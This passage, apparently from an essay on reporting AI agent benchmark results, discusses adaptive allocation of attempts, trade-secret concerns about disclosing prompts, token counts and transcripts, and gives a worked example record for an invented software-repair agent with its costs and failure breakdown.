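The AI Security Institute points out that evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance and give every task the same number. Some success rates become precise after a few runs, while others are still uncertain when the money runs out. Reaching a standard error of ten percentage points takes about nine attempts if the true success rate is 90%, but 25 if it is 50%. An evaluator could save money by giving more attempts to the uncertain tasks. The evaluator must set the stopping rule in advance, or they could keep testing a favoured agent until its score looked good. The rule must also account for very small samples, which can make a success rate look more certain than it is.

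The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and what evaluators with little money should do first. The evidence in the benchmark papers suggests that they should keep complete records of one run before adding more, so that readers can judge how much to trust the result and add runs of their own. Five runs would give a more precise result, but readers couldn't interpret it without token counts or limits.

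### Trade secrets

A company may also worry that disclosure would help its competitors. Its prompts and scaffold may have taken months to develop, and the size of its models is usually secret. Most of a useful record reveals none of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template replaces the prompt with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can recover the prompt from the hash, but an auditor who later sees the prompt can confirm that it was the one tested. The number of attempts reveals even less about how an agent works. Anthropic published its method for choosing among attempts in 2025, and publishing the number of attempts as well would have revealed little more.

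Token counts are hard to keep secret once a model is on sale, because any customer who runs the benchmark sees them on the bill. The objection to disclosing them is stronger for an unreleased model, which may have no price and whose totals could show competitors how much computation the company expects to need. The company could still publish a ratio between two settings, such as the 172-fold difference in compute reported for OpenAI's o3 preview, which was informative even without a price.

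Releasing full transcripts is riskier because competitors could use a model's reasoning to train their own models, and published benchmark questions may end up in the training data of later models. But the Princeton researchers have a good argument for releasing them. By reading transcripts of customer-service tests, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which final scores had hidden. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the counts and let an outside evaluator read the transcripts in confidence. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, which is a weaker safeguard than reading the transcripts themselves.

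### An example record

The following record is for an invented agent on an invented software-repair benchmark. It has more fields than most published results, but a program could fill in nearly all of them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline result | 136 of 200 tasks, or 68% (95% interval 61% to 74%) |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1, all 200 tasks, grader version 2.1.3 |
| Model | Model M, version of November 3, 2026, effort setting "high" |
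| Scaffold | Version 1.4, with a hash of the prompt and a digest of the software environment |
| Attempts | Four per task, each from a fresh start; 800 in all |
| Selection rule | A second model ranks the four repairs and submits the best |
| Feedback | The agent can run the project's existing tests but never sees the grader's verdict; one submission per attempt |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt, cached ones included, and two hours; the agent does not know either limit |
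| Success before selection | One attempt 52% (416 of 800); at least one of four 75% (150 tasks); all four 29% (58 tasks) |
| Agent's tokens | 160 million new input, 1.2 billion cached input, 24 million output with reasoning |
| Selector's tokens | 15 million new input, 1 million output |
| Prices | List prices on December 1, 2026, per million tokens: $2 new input, $0.20 cached input, $10 output |
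| Cost | Agent $800, selector $40, rented machines $40; $880 in total, or $4.40 per task and $6.47 per success |
| Time | Average attempt 30 minutes; median task 48 minutes with four attempts in parallel |
| Failed attempts | 251 wrong repairs, 96 at the token cap, 21 at the time limit, 10 with no submission, 6 machine faults that were not rerun |
| Left out of the cost | $300 of earlier runs on 40 other tasks, used to choose the settings |

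An announcement might give only the 68% success rate. With the record, a buyer can see that one attempt costs $1.05, including the machine, and succeeds 52% of the time. Four attempts with the selector cost $3.35 more per task and add 16 points, so each additional success costs about $21. That is worth paying if a programmer would otherwise spend an hour on the repair, but not if the bug can wait. Without a provider discount for cached input, the buyer would pay $15.20 per task for the four attempts and selector instead of $4.40.

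A researcher can see that the selector chose a wrong repair on 14 tasks where the agent had also produced a correct one, so a perfect selector would add seven points without any change to the agent. A safety evaluator would find the 96 attempts that reached the token cap most useful. They account for a quarter of all failures, and rerunning them with a higher cap would show whether the agent was stuck or had just run out of tokens.

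The developer should attach a file with the outcome, tokens and time of every attempt. Readers could then draw a budget curve, calculate pass@2, or leave out the six machine faults if they think the agent did not cause them. For a robot, the developer would also need to record the time allowed for each trial, the rules for repeating a failed movement, the time spent resetting the scene, and how often a person stepped in.
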